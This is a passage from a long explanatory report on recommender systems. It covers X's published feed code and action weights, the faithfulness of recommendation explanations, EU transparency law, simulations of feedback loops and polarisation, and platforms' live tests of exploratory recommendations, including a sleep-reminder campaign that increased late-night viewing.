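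X didn't update that code but published a new version in January 2026. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it of little use for understanding the live service. A release in May added a miniature trained model that outsiders could run. On 13 August, X added the numerical weights, its filtering rules and the code it uses to train and run the full model, according to a Russian report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

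Outsiders can now see how X weights users' actions. In August, copying a post's link had a weight of 20, or 40 times that of a like. Following the author had a weight of 4 and opening an external link 0.2. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, blocking −31.2 and reporting the post −234.

X's weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, are multiplied by the predicted chance that the viewer will take each action. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day.

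The release also helps explain why a post can be missing from a feed. Posts from strangers have to pass 26 more checks than posts from followed accounts, including a spam test that catches many posts that aren't spam. X accepts more mistakes when filtering strangers' posts because readers never asked to see them.

*The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* identifies a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score. As with the 2023 label, the step's presence in the code doesn't show how much it changes anyone's feed.

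The largest omission from X's published code is the trained model. X supplied made-up data and scaled-down configurations for experiments instead of real users' records and the full-size model's learned parameters. An outsider can therefore see that a reply has a weight of 5 but can't compute X's predicted probability that a particular person would reply. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* summarised the views of experts who considered the code uninformative because the data behind the AI were unclear.

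The public code also lacks some live settings. In the early December release, Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies, and a description saying that such posts get no credit for predicted replies. The final switch that would apply this rule wasn't included, so Mick could only guess that it was on. Other settings vary between experimental groups of users.

Careful readers can draw different conclusions from the same files. Antipov reported that the system removes posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found separate age limits for different sources and concluded that a single cutoff was too broad a description.

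Publishing code also can't prove that X runs it. In July, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to release the entire codebase and to let outside reviewers check that it matched the code on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. A successful check would show that the code was genuine, but outsiders would still lack the data needed to explain individual recommendations.

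Researchers who study public posts instead of code may not know who saw each post. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* analysed data on members of the US Congress from 2007 to 2019. Without viewing records, it couldn't separate people's willingness to engage with a post from their chance of seeing it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by collecting feeds themselves, in audits done without the platform's help.

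### Whether the reasons shown to users are true

Several platforms let users tap an item to ask "Why am I seeing this?" Typical answers are that the user follows the account, has liked similar posts or lives where the item is popular. Such a reason is faithful if the stated factor affected the recommendation, but an unfaithful reason can also sound plausible.

"You follow this account" is usually easy to verify, and explains how the post could become a candidate but not why it outranked hundreds of others from followed accounts. "You interacted with similar posts" may be true of the provocative post above, but leaves out that the system predicted the user would reply.

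The usual wording is especially misleading when the system is exploring. In the earlier slot-machine example, the system chose pottery because it had little data on the topic. A notice reading "Because you like pottery" would claim an interest for which the system had little evidence. "We are checking whether you like pottery" would be more accurate.

A platform could test the reason given in a notice by removing that factor and running the system again. If the item stayed in the same place, the reason would be doubtful, although, as with the two pottery views, a factor can matter even when removing it alone changes nothing. Users can't run this test, because if they stopped watching pottery and waited, the available posts, their other activity and perhaps the model would change in the meantime. Controls that let users reject a topic may improve a feed, but they don't show which factor caused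 a past recommendation.

X's new "Under the Hood" page lets eligible users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels that X applied to their account or posts, according to the TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. The file combines a month's labels into totals. It may help users understand why their own posts reached fewer people, but readers can't use it to find out why a particular post appeared.

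### Looking for readable features inside the model

Researchers have long explained individual recommendations by changing an input and seeing how the output changes, or by estimating each input's contribution. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that these methods typically don't reveal what the model's internal vectors mean. A newer approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

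*Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders' bias towards popular items, sets out the calculation. For a vector x, the autoencoder computes

a = ReLU(Wₑᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_d a + b

Here Wₑ, W_d and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Between the two steps, the autoencoder keeps only the K largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero. Training mainly reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, x̂.

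Suppose a recommender stores three interests in only two numbers: football as (1, 0), cooking as (0, 1) and clock restoration as (0.6, 0.8). A clock enthusiast's vector, (0.6, 0.8), could easily be mistaken for a mixture of football and cooking. An autoencoder with b = 0 and these three directions in its dictionary gives them values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If K is 1, it keeps only the largest value, the one for clock restoration, and reproduces the vector exactly.

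Researchers still have to work out what each entry means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) did this by comparing entries with known attributes of the items, in models that predict the next item from a user's sequence of actions. It also found that altering the entries reliably steered recommendations. Steering is stronger evidence than a convincing label because it shows that an entry affects the output, for example if turning up an entry named "clocks" brings more clock videos. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) aims for similar control over systems that recommend what similar users liked.

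These methods could help engineers better explain why a model predicted a 4% chance of a reply. But they would cover only one component of a feed like X's, and their reconstructions can omit details that affected a particular recommendation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates separate duties towards users and researchers. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small firms, to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must list the most significant criteria, the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria, and any options for changing the parameters. The article requires only a general description, so a platform can comply without explaining individual recommendations. The Act also gives users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that doesn't use profiling.

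Article 40 covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its recommender. Researchers studying risks to society can ask the platform directly for publicly accessible material, such as posts and their like counts. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and security arrangements before sending the platform a request. The platform may ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

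Researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules list data on recommendations and the results of A/B tests as examples of what researchers might request. Outsiders could therefore seek evidence that previously only a platform's staff and partners could obtain, such as that in Huszár and colleagues' study.

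Enforcement has so far centred on researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for obstructing researchers' access and for two other breaches, which concerned paid blue check marks and X's archive of advertisements. X published its new feed code the following month, according to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*. Releasing ranking code doesn't remedy any of those breaches. Researchers studying what people see also need the posts and the records of who saw them.

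## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Researchers without access to a platform's data can still model how recommenders and users affect each other over many rounds. The results follow from the rules they choose for recommender and user behaviour, so the main thing to check in each model is the assumption that produces its result.

### How a small preference can take over a feed

A recommender learns only from responses to items it chose to show, so each new version inherits the effects of earlier choices.

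Suppose a user clicks 60% of the football posts they see and 50% of the pottery posts. If their first feed has 50 posts on each topic, they click 30 football posts and 25 pottery posts. If the system divides the next feed in proportion to those clicks, about 55% of it (30/55) is football. The user then sees more football posts and clicks more of them, so football's share grows again. The last column shows what happens if the system reserves one post in five for exploration and splits those posts evenly between the topics.

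| Round | Football's share, no exploration | Football's share, with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 84% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% |

The user's tastes never change in this example. Football takes over the feed because the system counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. Comparing click rates would correct that error, but a system that always showed the topic with the higher rate would show only football from round two.

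### When exposure changes what people like

The feedback loop can also change the user's interests. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represented a user's interest in each item as a number. They proved that if the system keeps showing an item, this number will move arbitrarily far from its starting point under mild conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further.

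They then simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. The user was more likely to click on items of greater interest, and each response moved the user's interest in that item by up to 0.01. With four of the five recommenders, five items soon came to dominate both the feed and the user's interests. These four included the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, which both explore. The fifth recommender, which chose items at random, avoided this narrowing, but the user's interests still drifted slowly.

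The result depends on interest feeding on itself. In the simplest version of the model, interest follows this rule:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is positive, interest normally grows without limit. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, an interest of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and eventually settles at 2, however often the system shows the item. People who tire of a subject in this way wouldn't develop an interest that keeps growing.

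Jiang and colleagues found that a growing pool of items could also prevent the problem, because the system doesn't have to keep repeating the same ones. Adding five new items at every step was enough for Thompson sampling, but not for recommenders that knew the user's interests perfectly and never explored. The model's "items" can also stand for whole topics, in which case the new posts that platforms constantly receive enlarge the pool only when they introduce a new topic. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent, whereas many real recommenders work by linking similar users and items.

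### Short tests and slow tastes

*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, by Samsun Knight, summarises a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In this model, people enjoy a style of music or film more as they get to know it, but eventually tire of it. A platform that tries to maximise engagement can recommend too few unfamiliar styles.

First, the recommender stops its tests too early. In an invented example that ignores boredom, a listener gets 5 points of enjoyment from each familiar song. Songs in a new style give 2 points each for the first ten plays and 8 points each after that. After ten plays, the new style has produced 20 points, compared with 50 for the familiar one. After 30 plays, the new style is ahead by 180 to 150. It draws level only at 20 plays, so the recommender would reject it after any shorter test.

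The second is that the platform treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. If people show little interest in an unfamiliar style, it rates the style as bad and never shows it enough for them to learn to like it. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because its own choices keep producing the behaviour it predicts. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that such a platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero in the model. The platform may also alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a poor one, without detecting that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

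Correcting only the second mistake doesn't solve the problem, because a platform that understands familiarity perfectly will still explore too little if it looks only weeks ahead while tastes take years to form. If people learned to like new styles within the length of an ordinary test, the test would detect the benefit and this part of the argument would fail. The model is consistent with the disappointing short-term tests of exploration that Su and colleagues reported, but so is the simpler explanation that users dislike the unfamiliar items. Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials, with no human participants.

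### Whether a little randomness helps

Models give different results on whether adding random items is a good remedy for too little exploration. In Knight's model, moderate prediction errors make users better off in the long run, because users get a break from overplayed items and see more unfamiliar ones. Large errors make users worse off. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a little noise sped up the runaway drift in users' interests, because it helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew most quickly. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

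Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, used a language model to simulate 200 users over eight rounds of recommendations. They ran the simulation once with users who tried to broaden their tastes and once with users who relied on the recommender, then divided the number of categories shown to the first group by the number shown to the second. A higher ratio means users who seek variety get more of it.

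When the researchers replaced part of the lists from two film recommenders with random films, this ratio fell at first, reaching its lowest point when about 30% of the list was random and returning to its starting level only near 70%. They concluded that mild randomness is ineffective against filter bubbles.

However, the ratio can fall even when everyone's feed becomes more varied. If the variety-seekers see 12 categories and the others see 8, the ratio is 1.5. If random films add two categories to each feed, it falls to 14/10, or 1.4. The ratio may also partly reflect how much people browse. A completely random recommender scored 1.35 even though it ignores users' behaviour, perhaps because the simulation also made the variety-seekers more active. The simulated users' preferences matched those of real users only about 68% of the time. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that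 a few random items make a feed more responsive to people who want variety, but those items may still make feeds more varied.

### Users with conflicting preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app and when to stop. But if an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one even if the reflective side would have stopped.

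The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which the paper calls "moreishness".

If the user opens the app, the averages are:

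items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective side wants. The second covers the extra items that the user views on impulse, which take up time and bring no benefit. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance of an impulse to continue (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
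| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | About 10 | About 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions double in length while the benefit to the user disappears. At 90%, opening the app would leave the user 4 points worse off, so they stop using it. If p is instead zero and q rises to 0.9, the user again views ten items but gains 10 points. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell these cases apart.

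Impulse causes the losses in the table, but engagement and benefit can conflict even without it. Suppose p is zero and a platform can offer either short, useful tutorials (v = 3, q = 0.8) or long-winded ones (v = 1.5, q = 0.9). The long-winded ones produce twice as many views as the short ones (10 rather than 5) but half the benefit (5 points rather than 10). Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

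The benefit to the user can even rise with moreishness, up to a point. In the table's example, if v rises from 2 to 2 + p as content becomes more moreish, the benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 55%, then falls to zero at about 90%. The model treats only the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, so the calculated loss would be smaller if impulsive enjoyment were also given value. The model doesn't estimate how moreish any real platform is, but the paper suggests that platforms could investigate this by asking users how they felt after short and long sessions.

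### Popularity ranking and polarisation

A third kind of model covers how one person's likes affect what others see. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models people who mostly click on news that suits their existing views and are more likely to click on items near the top of the list. The platform ranks items by popularity, with one point for each click and extra points for each like or share.

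Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 10 likes, and a partisan one gets 60 clicks and 30 likes. With one point per click, the moderate article leads 100 to 60, but adding five points per like puts the partisan article ahead, 210 to 150. The partisan article then moves up the list, where more people click on it.

In simulations, the researchers raised the extra weight of a like or share from 0 to 100. The average gap between the positions of the news that left- and right-leaning users clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8 units. The average distance between the news people clicked on and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6. The ranking produced both increases without any information about politics and without personalisation.

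This result depends on people with extreme views liking and sharing more than moderates do. When Germano and colleagues made users equally likely to be active likers or sharers whatever their views, giving likes more weight instead reduced both polarisation and misinformation. Most users in the model hold views near the truth, so their likes then moved accurate, moderate items up the rankings. Personalising the rankings increased polarisation under either assumption but had little effect on misinformation.

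### Testing the popularity model on people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this model in two experiments with US residents, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In the first experiment, 432 people saw randomly ordered lists of ten articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list covered one event, with two articles from each of five political positions. Participants clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

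The results supported the main assumptions. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, and people favoured articles that matched their own political position. People on the far left would have liked or shared about 50% of the articles they opened, and those on the far right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Half of the lists used a single ranking for everyone, based only on clicks. The others had separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and gave each like or share 100 times the weight of a click. The researchers ran each version three times per topic, with about 253 participants' choices in each of the 24 runs.

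With the personalised, engagement-based rankings, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, although the increase was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between left and right grew on every topic except gender policies.

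The experiment changed personalisation and the weight of likes together, so only the simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. Participants' choices within a run influenced each other, and three runs per version were too few to test significance with each run as one observation. The pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. Participants had to choose an article on a divisive subject, and the study measured their clicks, not changes in their opinions.

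Germano and colleagues looked for effects on opinions in surveys taken around January 2018, when Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight. In Italy, the share of people describing their politics as non-moderate rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. In the United States, it rose by 4.4 to 7.3 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, although the lowest estimate was not statistically significant. A measure of affective polarisation in Italy rose by 0.067 points. Germano and colleagues describe this as about 0.9 standard deviations, but their own figures imply about 0.12.

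These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned people to the groups at random and the groups' views may have diverged for other reasons. The Italian survey also had no questions about Facebook. Italy was approaching an election when the change took effect, but the results there on both measures held when the researchers left out the months before the vote.

### What a simulation cannot establish

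Simulations with different rules can produce opposite results on the same question. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which long exposure to recommendations reduced the variety of content and created filter bubbles that users struggled to leave. In another, recommendations increased the variety of what each person bought but reduced variety across all customers. This can happen if each person buys more kinds of book but everyone buys the same few titles.

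A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and what conditions it needs, but not whether it operates on a particular platform, how many users it affects or how strong it is. Researchers can't directly observe some of the quantities that matter most, such as a person's true interest in a topic or how much watching a video makes them want to watch more. The models above also leave out much that affects real users, including "not interested" buttons and the news they get elsewhere.

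A model can match an experiment and still have this limit. D'Ignazi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the simulated and actual patterns of clicks in their second experiment. This is good evidence that their rules describe how people used a list of ten political articles on the researchers' website, but it doesn't show that the rules also describe how people use Facebook.

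## Platforms' own live tests of unfamiliar recommendations

A platform can test predictions about exploration by adding unfamiliar material to some users' feeds and comparing those users with everyone else. In companies' published tests, this usually changed total viewing by less than 1%, and viewing rose in most of the recent ones. A field experiment with sleep reminders had a much larger effect, opposite to its stated purpose.

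### The short-term cost

*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of how well people tolerate exploration, though not on a live platform. The researchers varied how many exploratory films they mixed into recommendations for more than 600 people. Some exploration had little effect on short-term satisfaction or behaviour, and the effect wasn't proportional to the amount. According to Microsoft Research's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the system picked the exploratory films at random, so choosing plausible unfamiliar items might reduce satisfaction even less. The study couldn't show whether people would keep returning to a service that mixed in such items for months.

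*Online Matching* (2023) describes a live test in which Google engineers used one place in a video service's feed to explore a pool of roughly ten million new videos. Total engagement fell by 0.05%. If engagement means viewing time, someone who watches for an hour a day would watch about two seconds less.

### Measuring benefits that arrive slowly

Ordinary A/B tests can miss the benefits of exploration because they end too soon. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from practitioners at several companies, reports that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Suppose a change will eventually raise that number by 0.10%, and the remaining gap halves every month. The test would show a rise of about 0.03% after two weeks and 0.05% after a month, and a platform could easily mistake increases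 this small for no effect.

Short and long tests can give opposite results. *Evaluating for the long term* cites an earlier industry paper in which signs of high-quality content were associated with lower predicted engagement but could increase long-term retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Results from the first few days of a test can also be misleading, because people react to the change itself. One platform discards those results for this reason, although some practitioners thought such reactions rarely alter the final decision.

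A second problem, which remains in longer tests, is that both groups usually draw on the same pool of content. Suppose a new pottery video is tried on the test group and people like it. The recommender then shows it to the control group too. The test group sees the trial videos that people dislike, but both groups benefit from the successful ones, so the comparison understates the value of exploration.

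Su and colleagues at Google therefore designed experiments that measure how exploration enlarges the pool of content, and then how a larger pool affects users over time. In *Online Matching*, the engineers measured the first effect by dividing the videos into ten slices and pairing a slice with 6% of users in each experiment. Each group had its own videos, so what the system learned in one group couldn't improve the other's pool, and the engineers could compare how many videos became discoverable in each slice. The 0.05% loss of engagement came from this test, in which exploration did enlarge the pool.

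According to Pinterest's *PinEqualizer* (2026), this design is a poor guide to how people would respond to the full pool of content, because a group that receives only a small part of it isn't using the normal service. Pinterest instead runs a long-term experiment that removes fresh content from one group's feeds and the same amount of randomly chosen content from another's. The amounts are equal so that the first group doesn't also have less to see. The company found that better retention eventually outweighed the short-term downsides of exploration.

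Pinterest's result concerns new items, which may still be on familiar subjects. A keen cook may value newly posted recipes but have no interest in other topics, so the benefit of fresh content doesn't establish that people gain from unfamiliar topics.

### Language models that propose new interests

Google's recent systems test unfamiliar topics more directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues described one in 2025 that runs two language models before the user opens the app. The first proposes new topic clusters, and the second picks those that users are likely to accept. For each pair of clusters, the first model makes five times as many proposals as the original system did, and the system stores the best ones in a table. When someone opens the app, the system only has to look up two clusters from their history and search for videos within the stored proposals.

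The engineers chose to use two models after simpler approaches failed. Giving the first model more examples of users' behaviour risked strengthening the feedback loop, because the model already had a 40% chance of repeating its training data. When they trained it directly on predicted approval, the share of its answers in the required format fell from over 99% to 2% after 5,000 training steps.

In live tests, the engineers compared the two-model system with other recommenders on the service, and it showed the highest proportion of videos from clusters new to the user. People also responded better to its videos than to those from recommenders that mainly serve known interests. The second model slightly reduced novelty but improved the response, and users engaged with more clusters overall. The increase in clusters was larger among the most active users, possibly because they had supplied more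 of the feedback that trained the second model.

The 2026 system tested by Wang, Huang and colleagues describes interests in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of clusters. It groups the user's past videos and gives a language model a few titles from each group. The model names the interest behind each group and suggests three related but new interests. After a safety filter checks the text, the system searches for matching videos and passes them to the normal ranking.

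A large model would be too expensive to run for billions of users, so the engineers used its answers to train smaller ones. They chose the smallest for the live test to save time and money, although another had produced more creative suggestions.

The experiment ran for more than 30 days. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. The number of active users and the number of users with several lasting interests each rose by 0.03%. A 0.04% increase in watch time is about one and a half seconds a day for someone who watches for an hour a day, but 400,000 hours a day for a service with a billion hours of daily viewing.

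Most of the gain in what the engineers call satisfied watch time came from casual users. The test can't show how much of the gain came from unfamiliar material, because the control group had descriptions of neither known nor novel interests. A better summary of what people already liked could have produced part of the increase.

### How later ranking stages treat novel items

In the 2026 test, videos from novel interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than those from known interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them once they appeared on screen. Wang, Huang and colleagues concluded that the later ranking models are poor at surfacing novel content.

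The first figure shows that a change to an early stage can lose much of its effect later. Videos from novel interests got about 59 impressions for every 100 of videos from known interests. Even with their higher success rate, they produced only about two-thirds as many views.

The second figure covers only the novel videos that the ranking model had judged most promising, so it doesn't show that the model was wrong to hold back the others. Suppose the search finds 100 familiar videos and 100 novel ones. Each familiar video has a 20% chance of being watched, while 59 of the novel ones have a 22.7% chance and the other 41 have a 5% chance. A ranking model that correctly rejects anything below 10% would produce both of Google's figures. To find out whether the model undervalues novel videos, engineers would need to show users a random sample of those it rejects.

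### A shopping app and a search for sequels

The Chinese shopping app Dewu also uses a language model to widen its recommendations. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts from a user's age, gender and past 30 days of searches. It infers the broader need behind a search, then looks for other products or subjects that might meet it. For example, a search for running shoes might suggest a wish to get fit, which could lead to yoga mats. The system keeps up to 16 such interests per user and retrieves 40 items for each.

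Dewu counted an item as novel if its top-level category was missing from the user's last 200 clicks. By this definition, 26.53% of the items from its new retrieval channel, which was built to surprise users, were novel, compared with 16.17% for the other channels.

The test covered 10% of users. The novelty rate of what people saw rose by 4.62%, and viewing time per person rose by 0.15%. It is unclear whether the 4.62% is a relative change, which would take the novelty rate from 14.24% to about 14.9%, or a rise in percentage points, which would take it to about 18.9%.

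Yong and colleagues also argue that the other channels learned from users' responses to the new items, because the channels' figure of 16.17% exceeds the control group's 14.24%. However, the 16.17% describes what the channels retrieved, while the 14.24% describes what users saw. A fair comparison would need the control group's retrieval rate.

*NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that predicts what a viewer might want after a particular video, such as the second part of a story or the answer to a riddle. If the viewer finishes or likes the first video, the system inserts the follow-up directly into the feed. Unlike the novel videos in Google's system, the follow-up doesn't have to compete with everything else in the normal ranking.

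In a test lasting several weeks on a service with about 100 million users, NEXT raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. The two rose almost equally, so people saw about as many different videos per hour as before. The test is therefore weak evidence that NEXT increased variety. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that relying on one chain of follow-ups may narrow what users see.

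The short-video app Kuaishou tried to recover users' interests that its training data had hidden. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that daily users rose by 0.069% (margin of error 0.01% to 0.13%) and the range of users' interests grew. Short-term engagement rose or didn't change significantly.

| Test | Change in use | Change in novelty or variety |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Huang and colleagues, Google | Watch time +0.04% | Topics engaged with +0.04% |
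| Yong and colleagues, Dewu | Viewing time per person +0.15% | Novelty rate of items shown +4.62% |
| Liu and colleagues, Meta | Watch time +0.53% | Distinct videos shown +0.51% |
| *ConAlign*, Kuaishou | Daily users +0.069% | Wider range of interests |

The tests use different definitions, so the last column doesn't rank the systems.

Platforms can also change how they present recommendations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a video service. Showing reasons for recommendations shifted viewing by 0.2% towards titles people hadn't watched before.

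### A film site that offered broader choices

An academic experiment suggests that people differ in how they respond to broader recommendations. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) studied 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, for six weeks in late 2022 (*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*). They grouped users by how varied their past ratings were, then randomly assigned them to the usual site, the site with an added row of broad recommendations, or the site with that row and a slider to set its diversity. They tracked users for three more months after removing the new features.

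Among people with narrow tastes, those with the slider logged in an average of 8.3 times a month during the experiment, compared with 5.7 for the control group, and the difference continued afterwards (6.2 against 4.3). But the films they rated were no more varied than the control group's.

People with varied tastes responded less well. During the experiment, those with the slider added an average of 0.69 films per visit to their wish lists, compared with 1.03 in the control group. Over the next three months, those who had had the broad row added 0.52, compared with 0.88. However, the broad row led them to rate more films while it was available.

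These results are tentative. Seven measures, three versions of the site, two kinds of user and two periods allow 84 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about four significant differences at the usual 5% level, and the researchers reported eight.

### The sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a larger experiment on one of China's biggest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep, and presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use.

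From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminder videos for a random 10% of users between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee one, and it stopped once the user had received one. A typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the intervention directly changed very little of anyone's feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. At least one reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of the boosted group and 2.26% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group (0.057 standard deviations), and overall use was 2.18% higher (0.020 standard deviations).

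These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. If the whole difference came from the 16% of users who received one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their overall use by about 14%. These are large effects for one extra video of under 30 seconds.

Overall use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, although three of the weekly estimates were not significant at the 5% level. The difference then faded. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

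### Did the reminders retrain the recommender?

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". They argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign put a celebrity in their feeds, they responded, and the system changed its later recommendations.

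Their model assumes that a platform changes its recommendations only when new evidence moves its estimate far enough:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true preference

Here w is the weight given to the new evidence. Suppose the system estimates that celebrity videos should make up 5% of a user's feed, but the ideal share is 25%. Ordinary browsing provides little evidence, so w is 0.1 and the estimate rises only to 7%. If the system ignores changes smaller than five percentage points, the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 15% and the feed changes.

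Two findings fit this account. The mix of recommendations changed and stayed different for eight weeks after the boost ended, which a brief reaction to an unusual video would not explain. Categories that often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds, including games, anime and sports, tended to gain share, while books, cars and current affairs lost it.

Luo and colleagues found evidence against an alternative explanation, that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. They separated what the system recommended from the share of those recommendations that people watched. That share rose in almost every category, and the rise was not significantly larger in categories close to celebrity content. Users also didn't spend more time on the platform's live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control, as they might have if the campaign had made them fonder of the platform in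 general.

Other evidence is less favourable. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% during the campaign, and was 2.04% afterwards. Games' share rose much more. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

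Habit may also explain part of the result, since a week of later nights could have shifted some people's routines. The lasting increase was concentrated at night, whereas a recommender that understood its users better should have attracted them at other hours too. If users prefer games and anime at night, the extra late viewing would also have changed their daily mix of videos without any new discovery about celebrities.

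The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but weaker evidence about why. The platform could test the explanation by preventing the recommender from learning from responses to the reminders in one randomly chosen group. If the increase persisted in that group, retraining on those responses couldn't be its main cause. The platform could also test the effect of boosting reminders from unknown people.

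Some users may have taken the advice. Among people who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the boosted group, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

### Selective publication and missing measures of welfare

Employees of Google, Meta and Dewu tested systems that their own companies had built. The university researchers who studied the sleep reminders also depended on the platform, which didn't tell them how large the boost was. Outsiders generally can't check such results without internal data, although the European rules described earlier may let some researchers request it.

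Companies can also choose which tests to publish. If a platform tried 200 changes that had no real effect, about five would show a statistically significant improvement by chance, and someone who read only about those five would think the changes worked. *ConAlign* says that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or negative effects on long-term engagement, so the published successes are unlikely to be typical. Publishing only significant results also tends to exaggerate real effects, because a test that overestimates a small benefit is more likely to reach significance.

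Most of the outcomes measure engagement, even when papers call them "viewer value" or "user satisfaction". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a longer session could mean that the content was more useful or that the user found it harder to stop. Retention is somewhat better evidence of benefit because people choose whether to return, but they may return out of habit.

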